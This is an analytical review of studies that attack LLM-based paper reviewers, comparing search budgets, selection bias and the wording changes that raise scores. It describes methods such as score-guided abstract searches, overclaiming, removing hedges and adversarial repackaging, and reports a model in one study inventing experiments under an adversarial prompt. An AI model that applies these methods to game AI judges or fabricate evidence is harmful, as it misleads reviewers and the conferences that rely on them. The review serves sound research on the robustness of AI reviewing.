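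The search took about five minutes for a typical ICLR submission of 7,500 words and cost a dollar, partly thanks to discounts for sending the same prompt repeatedly. If that dollar covers only one strategy, an author who tried three and kept the best result would pay about three dollars, which is still trivial compared with the cost of writing a paper.

### Which papers gain most?

Low scores are the easiest to raise. Li and colleagues grouped conference papers by their original AI rating. For papers rated below 4, the best of three strategies succeeded more than half the time, and successful attacks gained at least 1.25 points on average. For borderline papers, rated from 4 up to 7, it succeeded less than 30% of the time, and the average gain was around 0.75 points.

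Low-rated papers have more room to rise, and some of them probably got unluckily low ratings, so their scores would tend to go up on a second reading even without rewriting. Kaneko included only manuscripts from the lower half of the scale, where these attacks seem to work best. A set of ordinary submissions would probably have gained less.

A paper's starting score also limits how useful the attack is to its author. A borderline paper needs only a small increase to be accepted, but the attack is less likely to produce one. A clear reject gains more but may still fall short.

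Rewriting and meaning-preserving rewriting worked more often on human-written papers than on AI-generated ones, but among papers with low initial ratings, Overclaiming worked more often on the AI-generated ones. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-generated papers may already be close to the style that an AI reviewer rates highly, leaving less for a paraphrase to improve. This is possible, but the papers also differed in venue and subject. All the human-written papers were machine-learning papers from ICLR, while 15 of the 40 AI-generated ones came from other fields. One of the four groups in this comparison also had only about 12 results.

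The attack was weaker on the study's remaining 20 papers, which were medical and health articles accepted by *Nature Communications*. Li and colleagues used only the Rewriting strategy on these, with the journal's own review criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded on 20% of the articles, with an average gain of 0.66 points among the successes. With GPT 5.4 Mini, it succeeded on 5%, with a gain of one point.

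With 20 articles, these percentages represent four successes and one success. The one-point gain with GPT 5.4 Mini therefore comes from a single article. A test with a 5% threshold will count up to about one in 20 papers as successes even when nothing has changed, so that result is hard to distinguish from no effect.

Li and colleagues think length may explain the difference. The journal articles had about 18,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for the conference papers, so the abstract was only 1.5% of the text and the reviewer read much more before giving its rating. The articles' quality may also explain it, since they had already passed peer review at a selective journal, and better-rated conference papers were also harder to improve. Twenty articles are too few to separate the two explanations.

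According to Li and colleagues, the 20% success rate with Gemini 3 Flash is comparable to the same strategy's rate on conference papers. This suggests that when Gemini 3 Flash is the reviewer, a single strategy's success rate is far below the best-of-three rate of 38%.

### What a longer search buys

To test whether more searching would help, Li and colleagues took one paper for which Gemini 3 Flash had failed to find a significantly better abstract. They ran 50 rounds instead of 5, with four rewrites per round and eight reviews per rewrite. This came to 200 rewrites and 1,600 reviews, compared with 2,056 reviews in a full PAA search.

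The ordinary search had raised this paper's rating by about half a point, which counted as a failure. The longer search added about one more point, for a total gain of around 1.5. Li and colleagues put the larger budget at about 17 times the normal one, but they also say the normal budget would have covered 1.56 of the 50 rounds, which would make the larger budget 32 times the normal one. The longer search therefore cost between $17 and $32.

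This result comes from only one paper, and a search with 200 rewrites to choose from is more likely to find one that scored well by luck. Even so, the result suggests that Kaneko's gains may have been larger than those in Li and colleagues' main experiment because Kaneko's search produced 264 drafts per paper, while theirs usually produced 20.

As Li and colleagues point out, the result also means that authors who can pay for more searching have an advantage. At these prices the advantage is small for anyone with a research budget, though an author could spend far more than Li's team did.

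### Rewriting everything except the evidence

An attacker can also raise the score more in a few attempts by changing more of the paper, as Yang and colleagues did with adversarial repackaging.

Yang and colleagues built a set of more than 500 unpublished preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted up to April 2026. To avoid papers that could have been in the AI reviewers' training data, they removed anything that had already appeared at a conference or in a journal. They also removed surveys, very short papers and papers with a single author. Several LLMs then reviewed the remaining papers, and the team kept those with moderate scores, reasoning that very weak papers have too little substance to be useful tests and that very strong ones will probably get published anyway.

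Each version of a paper got three reviews under ICLR's guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the mean rating rose by at least one point. One rating rising from 3 to 6 was therefore enough if the other two stayed the same.

Across the three AI reviewers, the attack raised the rating by an average of 1.21 points and succeeded on 75.1% of papers. The average gain includes failed attacks, unlike Li and colleagues' headline gains. Over all papers, the gain is more than twice the rough estimate of 0.33 to 0.5 points for Li and colleagues' abstract attack.

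A gain of 1.21 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the scores of good and bad papers usually are. To check that their AI reviewers gave sensible scores, Yang and colleagues had them score 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that had already been accepted or rejected. The last two columns below give the average scores for the rejected and accepted papers.

| AI reviewer | Preprints before attack | Preprints after attack | Gain | Papers gaining at least 1 point | Rejected ICLR papers | Accepted ICLR papers |
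|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% | 5.14 | 6.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% | 5.37 | 6.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% | 5.26 | 6.43 |

For both Claude models, accepted papers scored 0.94 points higher than rejected ones. The attack raised scores by more than that without changing any of the evidence. A typical rejected ICLR paper that gained as much would score higher than a typical accepted one.

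The preprints in the experiment started with much lower scores than the rejected ICLR papers. After the attack, the two Claude models rated them about the same as unmodified rejected ICLR papers. Only GPT-5-mini scored them a good part of the way from the rejected papers to the accepted ones, and it had already rated them much higher before the attack.

Papers with better starting scores may not gain as much. Yang and colleagues found that scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as results on only one dataset. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Together with Li and colleagues' weaker results for borderline papers, this suggests that it is easier to move a paper from a clear rejection to near the threshold than well past it. Kaneko's averages of up to 6.4 at ICLR are an exception, if they are right.

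### Why did PAA do so much worse in a rerun?

Yang and colleagues also compared their attack with three other methods on a subset of their papers (the reported percentages would fit a subset of 60). The first was what Baumann and colleagues call paper laundering, a single rewrite of the whole paper. The second, a "research agent", revised the whole paper over eight rounds using a fixed list of common improvements, without trying to game the reviewer. The third was PAA.

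| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper laundering | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| PAA | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Research agent | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Adversarial repackaging | +1.53 | +1.02 |

PAA raised the score by at least one point on 36.7% of papers with Sonnet 4 and 30.0% with Sonnet 4.5. Its average gains were close to the 0.4 points Kaneko got at ICLR from plain paraphrasing, and far below the 1.0 to 2.2 points Kaneko got from PAA. They were barely larger than the gains from rewriting the whole paper once.

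A likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues ran a much smaller search, with 24 drafts instead of 264, going by the settings in their appendix. If every draft got three reviews, the search used 72 reviews instead of about 2,000.

Li and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their main attack tried 20 abstracts, close to the rerun's 24, and its estimated average gain over all papers was 0.33 to 0.5 points, similar to the rerun's 0.27 to 0.46. The agreement is rough because Li and colleagues' figure comes from the best of three strategies, two of which go beyond paraphrase. Still, two groups with different judges and different papers both gained roughly half a point or less from a short search of the abstract, while Kaneko's search and Li and colleagues' 50-round search both gained much more.

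Steadier ratings may explain another part of the gap. Yang and colleagues ran the Claude reviewers at a low temperature, so luck raises the highest of their 24 scores only a little, whereas it can raise the highest of 264 noisier scores a lot. If Kaneko's reported scores are the ones the search used, they would be too high for that reason.

The two studies also use slightly different rating scales. In the ICLR rubric that Yang and colleagues used, a reviewer who moves from just below the threshold to just above it adds one point. On Kaneko's version of the scale, every step is two points. If the reviewers treated Kaneko's 4 and 6 as the ratings on either side of the threshold, the same move added two points. This can't explain the whole difference, because other steps are two points on both scales. It also doesn't explain Kaneko's large gains at the other four conferences.

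Several other differences between the studies explain little or point the wrong way:

- The papers had similar scores to begin with. Kaneko's ICLR manuscripts averaged 4.2, and the papers in the rerun averaged 3.88 with Sonnet 4 and 4.33 with Sonnet 4.5.
- Sonnet 4 was a judge in both studies, and it wasn't an especially tough one for Kaneko. When Kaneko optimised abstracts against Sonnet 4 and had it score the results, the average over all five conferences was 4.5. The average for the originals, over all three judges, was 2.7.
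- The attacking model in the rerun also got the full reviews, which should have helped it.
- Yang and colleagues mention no similarity or perplexity filter for the rerun. Without the filters, the attacking model would have had more freedom to change the abstract.

Yang and colleagues could not replicate PAA exactly because Kaneko withheld the attack code to prevent misuse. They had to rebuild the method from the paper, whose text and pseudocode don't quite agree. They were also using PAA as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to run thousands of reviews per paper to make it perform as well as possible.

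The rerun is therefore good evidence that an author should expect a gain of less than half a point from a scaled-down version of PAA, but it doesn't refute Kaneko's results for the full search. A full-length search on the same papers, with new reviews of the winning abstracts, would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the search budget and how much to luck.

### The gains side by side

The last column of this table gives the average gain, and the set of papers behind each average matters as much as the number.

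| Study | Judges | Text edited | Success criterion | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Sonnet 4 | Abstract | None per paper; compares average scores | +1.0 to +2.2 at ICLR, over all papers |
| Li and colleagues | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract | Higher mean over eight reviews, with p < 0.05 (about 38% of conference papers) | +0.88 and +1.31, over successful attacks only |
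| Yang and colleagues | Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Presentation of the whole paper | Mean rating up by at least 1 point (75.1% of papers) | +1.21, over all papers |
| PAA rerun by Yang and colleagues | Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | Abstract | Mean rating up by at least 1 point (36.7% and 30.0% of papers) | +0.46 and +0.27, over all papers |

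## How much of the rise is luck, and how much comes from the feedback?

A search that scores hundreds of drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will show a gain even if no draft is better than the original. An AI reviewer's ratings vary from run to run, so the top draft is often one that received a high rating by chance.

### Why the best of 264 scores is too high

Suppose a full PAA search writes 264 drafts and the AI reviewer has no real preference among them. If it reviewed each draft thousands of times, every average would come out at 5, the same as the original's. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so they typically miss that average by about a point. A draft's score is the mean of eight ratings, which has a standard deviation of

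1 / √8 ≈ 0.35

About two-thirds of the drafts will score between 4.65 and 5.35, but the search returns only the highest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 264 scores lies on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean:

expected overestimate ≈ 2.8 × 0.35 ≈ 1.0

Selection bias makes the winning draft appear to have risen from 5 to 6, although it is still worth a 5.

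Ratings on the ICLR scale that Kaneko used come in steps of two, so they can't be normally distributed, but this makes little difference. If the judge gives every draft a 4 half the time and a 6 half the time, the standard deviation is again 1. Each draft has a 1 in 256 chance of getting a 6 on all eight ratings, so with 264 drafts there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Otherwise, the top draft almost always has seven 6s and a mean of 5.75. On average the top draft scores 5.9, although its true value is 5.

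Adding drafts increases the bias slowly. With eight reviews per draft, it is about 0.5 points for the best of 8 drafts, 0.8 for the best of 64 and 1.2 for the best of 2,640. The number of reviews has a larger effect, since four times as many per draft would halve the bias. If Kaneko's plot of the gain over 32 rounds follows the best draft so far, luck alone would make the curve climb quickly and then flatten.

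The pseudocode in Algorithm 1 makes the problem worse because it gives each of the first eight drafts only one review, so their scores have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.35. Under the same assumptions, one of those eight drafts, all written before the search uses any feedback, would win about three-quarters of the time, and the overestimate would grow to about 1.5 points.

Real drafts are not all equally good, of course. If their true values have a standard deviation of τ and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of s, then the real share of the winner's lead over the average draft is

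τ² / (τ² + s²)

With τ and s both at 0.35, the winning draft scores 1.4 points above the average draft, and half of that gap is real. A published gain can't be split this way unless the study also reports how much repeated ratings of the same text vary.

### Which studies reviewed the winner again?

To correct for luck, the researcher can have the judge review the winning draft again after the search and ignore the scores that made it win. The new ratings also have errors, but these are as likely to be too low as too high. Eight more reviews would add less than half a percent to the cost of a PAA search.

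The overestimates in this table assume equally good drafts and are in units of the standard deviation of a single rating.

| Search | Drafts compared | Reviews per draft | Overestimate | New reviews of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko (PAA) | 264 | 8 | 1.0 | None mentioned |
| Li and colleagues, main search | 20 | 6 | 0.8 | Eight |
| Li and colleagues, 50 rounds on one paper | 200 | 8 | 1.0 | None mentioned |
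| Yang and colleagues | Up to 8 | 3 | 0.8 | None mentioned |
| PAA rerun by Yang and colleagues | 24 | 3 | 1.1 | None mentioned |

Kaneko describes the main results as averages from "three LLM-as-a-Reviewer runs". The phrase probably refers to the three judge models, but it could mean three new runs on each winning abstract.

Li and colleagues used six reviews per draft during the search and then sampled eight new ones for the results they report, so selection bias should not affect their main success rates and gains. The eight ratings in their example of an unstable judgement have a standard deviation of 0.64. With that much noise, and without the new reviews, the best of 20 equally good drafts would look about half a point better than it is. In their 50-round search, luck could account for about 0.6 of the 1.5 points gained if the ratings they plot are the ones that guided the search.

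Luck can't explain most of what Yang and colleagues gained from adversarial repackaging. For luck alone to produce the average rise of 1.21 points from at most eight versions, single ratings would need a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is implausible for the Claude reviewers at a temperature of 0.1. Their loop also uses the review text instead of simply picking the highest rating. In their PAA rerun, however, a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.41 would be enough for luck to produce the whole gain of 0.27 to 0.46 points, so the scaled-down PAA may not have improved those abstracts at all.

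### Low scores tend to rise anyway

Selection bias can also enter before the search starts, when researchers choose which papers to attack. Kaneko chose only manuscripts with low AI scores, and some of them had probably just been unlucky. Those will tend to score higher on the next reading even without a rewrite. This is regression to the mean. If μ is the average over all papers and ρ is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper, then a paper with a first score of r can expect a second score of about

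μ + ρ × (r − μ)

Suppose the average paper gets a 5 and ρ, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper, is 0.5. A paper that got a 3 from one review can expect a 4 from the next, a one-point gain with no editing. If the 3 was instead the mean of eight reviews, the correlation with the mean of another eight would be about 0.89, and the expected second score would be about 3.2. The gain to expect without editing therefore depends on how many reviews Kaneko used to choose the manuscripts, and on whether those same reviews also supplied the "original" scores. Kaneko doesn't specify either.

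A much larger experiment shows how strong the effect can be. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 4,200 versions of 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. (Ming Li led this group. Lin Li led the different group that ran the one-dollar abstract search.) They chose 20 papers from each of six bands of average human rating, so the AI reviewers' scores did not affect the selection. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote the full papers while trying to preserve the methods, results and scientific meaning. Five AI reviewers scored every version, usually once each, under a standard prompt and a strict one that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings. The experiment cost about $29,000.

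One kind of rewrite strengthened six aspects of the presentation at once. This is how the overall score changed, with papers grouped first by the AI reviewer's original score and then by the human one:

| Original score | Change, grouped by AI score | Change, grouped by human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

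The gains are only slightly larger for papers that humans rated low, but they should be much larger if the rewrites mainly helped weak papers. Most of the pattern in the middle column probably comes from the noise in a single AI review and the limits of the scale, since a paper with a score of 1 can't go down.

Even rewrites that toned a paper down raised low scores. GPT-5.5 made the claims more cautious, the scope narrower or the language plainer, among other changes. Under the standard prompt, papers that Qwen 3.5 Flash had first given a 6 or 7 gained an average of 0.54 points from these rewrites, while papers it had first given at least an 8 lost 0.76. Qwen's average score for the originals was 6.9, so a 6 was low. Ming Li and colleagues themselves warn that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern.

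The same caution applies when Lin Li and colleagues report that papers with low AI ratings are the easiest to attack. But they averaged eight reviews per paper, so chance should account for only a small part of the gain of at least 1.25 points in their successful attacks.

### Three chances to pass one test

Lin Li and colleagues removed one source of luck with their new reviews but let in another. A paper counted as a success if any of its three rewrites passed the 5% test. If the rewrites have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

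1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The tests aren't quite independent, because all three compare a rewrite with the same eight reviews of the original. If those reviews happened to be harsh, all three rewrites look good. With this overlap, the false-positive rate is about 12%, still more than double the nominal 5%.

The reported success rate was 38%. If 12% of the papers that the attack can't improve pass anyway, the attack works on roughly 30% of papers, so most of the successes are not due to luck.

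The looser success rate, which counts any rise in the mean, exceeded 60%, but this is very weak evidence that rewriting helps. Suppose again that rewriting does nothing. The original and its three rewrites are then equally likely to get the highest mean, so at least one rewrite beats the original 75% of the time. Ties would lower that figure somewhat, but luck alone could still produce a rate of 60%.

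### What happens if nobody edits the paper?

The most direct way to measure luck is to send the same paper to the judge again. Hatzel and colleagues did this in *Review Arcade* with 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences. About a third had been rejected, and the rest had appeared at ACL 2025. The overall score runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

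In their loop, Qwen3.6-35B reviews and edits a paper ten times. They ran it with three sets of instructions. The constrained version allowed only cosmetic edits. The default version neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The adversarial version allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including invented results. As a baseline, the model reviewed the unedited paper ten more times. The table compares the last score with the first.

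| Edits | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Adversarial | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Constrained | 22% | 42% | 36% |

Hatzel and colleagues report in their abstract that 36% of papers scored higher after cosmetic edits, but 27% scored higher with no edits at all. The edits raised the share of papers with higher scores by about nine percentage points and lowered the share with lower scores by about six. The effect is statistically significant but small, with an average change of about 0.2 standard deviations. Rejected papers did better, with 42% rising and 19% falling.

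The loop always reports the last version, so these numbers don't suffer from selection bias. An author who kept the best of ten reviews could have reported a gain for far more than 27% of the unedited papers. When the team ran the same judge with the same prompt three times on each paper, the three scores were not all the same for 79% of papers. Regression to the mean isn't a problem either, because humans had made the accept and reject decisions, and the scores of unedited rejected papers were no more likely to rise than to fall.

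Allowing the model to fabricate evidence helped less than one might expect. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, and Hatzel and colleagues suspect that these additions introduced contradictions that lowered the score in the next review. They also think the model's safety training may have kept it from inventing results more boldly.

The experiment shows that editing in response to reviews is slightly better than doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the reviews caused the improvement. To test that, it would have needed a control in which the model made ten rounds of cosmetic edits without reading any reviews.

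### How far does a single rewrite get?

A loop is worth running only if it beats one good rewrite. Baumann and colleagues tested single rewrites in their paper laundering experiment. For each of 60 random ICLR 2026 papers, they gave a language model the full LaTeX source, the AI review and the current score, and asked it to improve the whole paper in one go, aiming for a perfect 10. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

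They repeated this with four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three AI reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which makes 24 combinations. The score rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the better rewriter with all three reviewers.

Luck affects this number less than it affects most of the gains from searches. The team picked the papers at random, so lucky and unlucky first scores should cancel out, and they averaged over all the rewrites instead of keeping the best. But the number doesn't measure wording alone, because the prompt told the model to add missing comparisons, related work and methodological details if the reviewers had asked for them.

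That may be why Hatzel and colleagues could not reproduce the result. They based their default prompt on the laundering prompt but removed the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. After ten rounds, scores had risen for 31% of papers and fallen for 25%, which did not meet their threshold for significance. It may also have mattered that their loop made one edit at a time instead of rewriting the whole paper, and that scoring in half-point steps can hide small improvements.

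Even a single laundering rewrite uses feedback, since the model gets a review. It just doesn't get a second one.

### Does a review help the next rewrite?

Ming Li and colleagues came closest to isolating the value of feedback. In their joint rewrite, a model strengthens all six aspects of presentation at once, without a review. In the recursive condition, the same model then applied the same prompt to its own output twice more. In the guided condition, the model reviewed its first rewrite and used that review in a second pass. Comparing the guided second pass with the unguided one shows what the review added.

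All changes are relative to the original paper and averaged over the five AI reviewers. The two unguided figures for GPT-5.5 are calculated from the reported differences.

| Rewriting model and review prompt | One pass | Two passes, no review | Two passes, guided by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | +0.02 | about +0.05 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | +0.05 | about +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Opus 4.8, standard | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.40 |
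| Opus 4.8, strict | +0.46 | +0.62 | +0.56 |

A second pass raised the scores of Opus 4.8's rewrites, but guiding it with the review did not raise them further. In all four rows, the guided version scored slightly lower than the unguided one, by 0.01 to 0.07 points in matched comparisons. Differences this small could be chance, especially because the two conditions started from separately generated first rewrites. Individual AI reviewers also disagreed about the effect of guidance, which ranged from −0.28 to +0.10 points with Opus 4.8 as the rewriter. A third pass added little for Opus 4.8 and brought GPT-5.5's gains only to +0.08 and +0.15.

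The choice of rewriting model mattered far more than the feedback. One pass by Opus 4.8 raised the score more than three passes by GPT-5.5 did. Opus 4.8 was also the only model whose joint rewrites raised the average score with every reviewer under both prompts.

This experiment may understate how much feedback helps. The rewriting model wrote the review, but a different model usually gave the final score, so a review by Opus 4.8 might not identify what Gemini dislikes. However, guidance still didn't help when GPT-5.5 was the rewriter, reviewer and final judge (−0.03 points under the standard prompt and −0.13 under the strict one). The instructions may also have held the guided version back, because they told the model to moderate anything the review called overstated or too broad. They also required the model to address the weaknesses in the review, which Yang and colleagues found often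 backfires.

The biggest difference from PAA is that the model never received the scores of different versions. One review describes the faults of one text, while eight scored drafts let the attacking model compare wordings and find which ones the judge scores higher, even if no reviewer would ever mention them.

### What the comparisons with other loops can settle

Yang and colleagues did find a large advantage for their own loop, adversarial repackaging, which gained 0.8 to 1.2 points more than one laundering rewrite on the same papers. Repackaging had more chances to get lucky because it ran for up to eight rounds, but with such steady ratings, luck should account for only a small part of the lead. It is harder to tell what accounts for the rest, because repackaging differed from laundering in having more rounds of editing, a list of strategies, new reviews every round and a rule for rejecting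 bad versions. The "research agent", which revised the paper over eight rounds from a fixed list of improvements, got more than half of the full loop's gain. So a good part of the advantage seems to come from repeated revision of the whole paper, and the tailored choice of strategies adds to it.

Kaneko's plain-paraphrase baseline tests feedback more directly, since it uses as many drafts as PAA but no scores. It gained only 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the conference, and Kaneko concludes that the scores matter. The description leaves out a detail needed to judge whether that conclusion follows.

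If the baseline also reports the best of its 264 paraphrases, it benefits from luck as much as PAA does, and the gap between them must come from the feedback. But luck could then have added at most 0.4 points at ICLR, which would mean that single ratings had a standard deviation of no more than about 0.4, on a scale where neighbouring ratings are two points apart. The judge would have had to give the same draft the same rating about 24 times out of 25. If the baseline is instead the average of the 264 paraphrases, selection bias raises only PAA's score, and the comparison overstates the value of feedback by up to a point. Given how much AI reviewers vary in the other studies, the baseline seems at least as likely to be an average.

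Another of Kaneko's experiments gives a partial answer. To test transfer, Kaneko had abstracts that PAA had optimised for one judge scored by the other judges. Those scores played no part in choosing the winner, so they work like new reviews. These are averages over all five conferences, where the original abstracts scored 2.7 and the plain paraphrases about 3.0:

| Judge used in the search | Score from the same judge | Score from other judges |
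|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 |

With the same judge, the average gain over the original is about 1.6 points. With other judges it is 0.8, which is about 0.5 more than the gain from plain paraphrasing. Any regression to the mean would have raised the plain paraphrases' scores too, so subtracting their gain also removes most of that effect.

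Half a point probably underestimates the search's effect on its own target judge, because some of what PAA learns may be specific to that judge and lost in transfer. The effect of scored feedback in Kaneko's experiment therefore probably lies between about 0.5 points and 1.3 points, the gap between PAA and plain paraphrasing with the same judge. A better test would compare PAA with an otherwise identical version that shuffles the scores before the attacking model gets them. Both versions would have the same number of drafts and the same amount of luck, so new reviews of the two winning drafts would show how much the feedback adds.

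## Which changes of wording move the score?

A paraphrase search returns the wording that scored highest but doesn't show why, because that version may differ from the original abstract in a dozen ways. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to change one feature at a time while keeping the abstract's reported results the same.

### Six features, each rewritten in two directions

Ming Li and colleagues tested this in their experiment on whether reviews improve the next rewrite. They chose six features of scientific writing and had two models rewrite each paper in opposite directions on each feature. The table shows the average change in the overall rating, on a ten-point scale, across both rewriting models, all five AI reviewers and both review prompts.

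| Feature | Stronger version | Change | Weaker version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | Plays down the advantage over other methods | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | States claims and novelty assertively | +0.19 | States them cautiously | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope framing | Describes the findings as broadly as the evidence allows | +0.14 | Ties them to the settings tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
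| Contribution salience | Announces the contributions explicitly | +0.19 | Works them into the narrative | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | Uses more formal technical language | +0.14 | Uses plainer language | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | Uses sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | Uses simpler vocabulary and syntax | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The score gap between the two versions is more informative than either version's change from the original. Both changes are measured from the same review of the original, so an unusually high or low first score shifts them equally and doesn't affect the gap. A language model wrote both versions, so a general preference for machine-written prose can't explain why one scores higher.

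Evidence framing, novelty stance and scope framing affect the score most. For each, the stronger version scored higher on more than 100 of the 120 papers. They also changed how often a paper got at least a 6, the lowest rating on the accept side, by 13, 12 and 9 percentage points respectively. Fancier vocabulary and longer sentences made practically no difference.

For novelty and scope, the cautious version lowered the score about twice as much as the bold version raised it. A researcher who limits a claim to the datasets tested could therefore get a lower score than one who describes the same results more broadly.

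The features overlap, as Ming Li and colleagues acknowledge. A more assertive claim of novelty often sounds broader too, so the gaps can't simply be added up.

### One reviewer marked down nearly everything

The averages hide large differences between AI reviewers. These are the changes for papers rewritten by GPT-5.5 and scored under the standard prompt:

| AI reviewer | Original score | Bolder novelty | More cautious novelty | Stronger evidence framing | Weaker evidence framing |
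|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.12 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.23 | −0.33 | +0.36 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.29 | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.44 |

On average, Sonnet 5 scored all twelve kinds of rewrite by GPT-5.5 below the untouched paper, though it still scored bold claims above cautious ones. With Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, the six stronger versions lost much less, and one of them gained slightly.

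At the other extreme, stronger evidence framing raised the score by 0.93 points with one combination of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. An author who doesn't know which model will score the paper can therefore guess the better direction for an edit, but can't be sure that the edited text will score higher than the original.

### The penalty for hedging

A second experiment looked at confidence more closely. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. They told the model to leave the evidence and the scope of each claim unchanged. The versions differ mainly in hedges, which limit a claim ("may", "suggests"), and boosters, which strengthen it ("clearly", "demonstrates").

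All six AI reviewers gave the confident versions higher average scores, by margins ranging from about 0.1 points with GPT-5.5 to 0.8 with GLM-4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and the reverse for 2.8%.

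However, the cautious versions differed more from the originals than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. About 80% of the sentences in the confident versions were unchanged. So the comparison mostly measures the effect of adding a lot of hedges.

All six LLM reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues then changed only the hedges and boosters and tested the results on three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was significant only with Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the cautious versions didn't reliably raise scores.

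An author who already writes with normal confidence therefore has little to gain from adding words like "clearly", while one who hedges heavily has more to gain from hedging less.

Some of this penalty may be reasonable. "Appears to work" signals weaker evidence than "works", and a hedge every 75 words or so would irritate many human readers. Both teams compared AI scores with human scores only for the original papers, so their results don't show whether human reviewers would have deducted as many points.

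The same experiment compared wording typical of native and non-native English writers, without adding grammatical mistakes. The average scores were almost identical, and none of the six reviewers significantly favoured either version. The difference was detectable, since GPT-5.5 favoured the native-style version 6.8 times as often as the other when prompted to give substantial weight to linguistic style. The near-identical scores fit Ming Li and colleagues' finding that vocabulary and syntax hardly matter.

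### Which strategies survived the search?

Yang and colleagues counted which editing strategies appeared in the successful rounds of their adversarial repackaging loop. Their main measure, the accepted exposure rate, is the share of rounds using a given strategy that produced a new best version. The rate across all rounds was 30.8%.

| Strategy | What it does | Accepted exposure rate | Present in a paper's first successful round |
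|---|---|---|---|
| Repositioning related work | Compares the paper explicitly with earlier work to bring out what is new | 49.3% | 44.7% |
| Expanding the discussion | Adds analysis of existing results | 44.9% | 66.0% |
| Removing self-deprecation | Deletes words such as "modest" and "preliminary" | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| Reframing the abstract | Replaces vague claims with concrete results | 37.4% | 42.6% |
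| Strengthening the contribution list | Lists the paper's contributions prominently | 36.8% | 87.2% |
| Formatting tables | Organises results visually | 29.8% | not given |
| Polishing prose | Removes awkward or redundant wording | 27.8% | not given |
| Adding algorithm boxes | Sets out a method as formal steps | 26.5% | not given |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reframing raises scores more than polishing does. The top two strategies change how a reviewer interprets the work, while formatting and polishing did slightly worse than the average round. However, removing self-deprecation, which they class as a surface edit, did better than reframing the abstract. Its success fits the penalty for hedging.

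These rates can't show how much each strategy contributed, because a round usually combined several. The five percentages in the last column add up to 285%, so a first successful round contained almost three of those five strategies on average. A successful round counts toward the rate of every strategy in it, including any that had no effect.

The attacking model chose its strategies in response to the reviews rather than at random, so it probably repositioned related work most often when reviewers had complained about novelty. That complaint may be easier to answer than one about missing experiments. When a strategy was used also matters, because improvements came more easily in the early rounds. The percentages in the last column are also consistent with a group of only 47 papers, compared with about 500 in the full dataset.

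Ming Li and colleagues changed one feature at a time, which is a better test of cause, and their results fit the broad pattern. Emphasising comparisons helped a good deal, explicitly listing contributions helped a little, and changing the vocabulary had almost no effect.

Formatting seems to matter much more when LLM judges compare chatbot answers. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of bias in LLM judges, used pairs of answers in which one had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Research papers already have headings and tables, which may be why adding more has so little effect.

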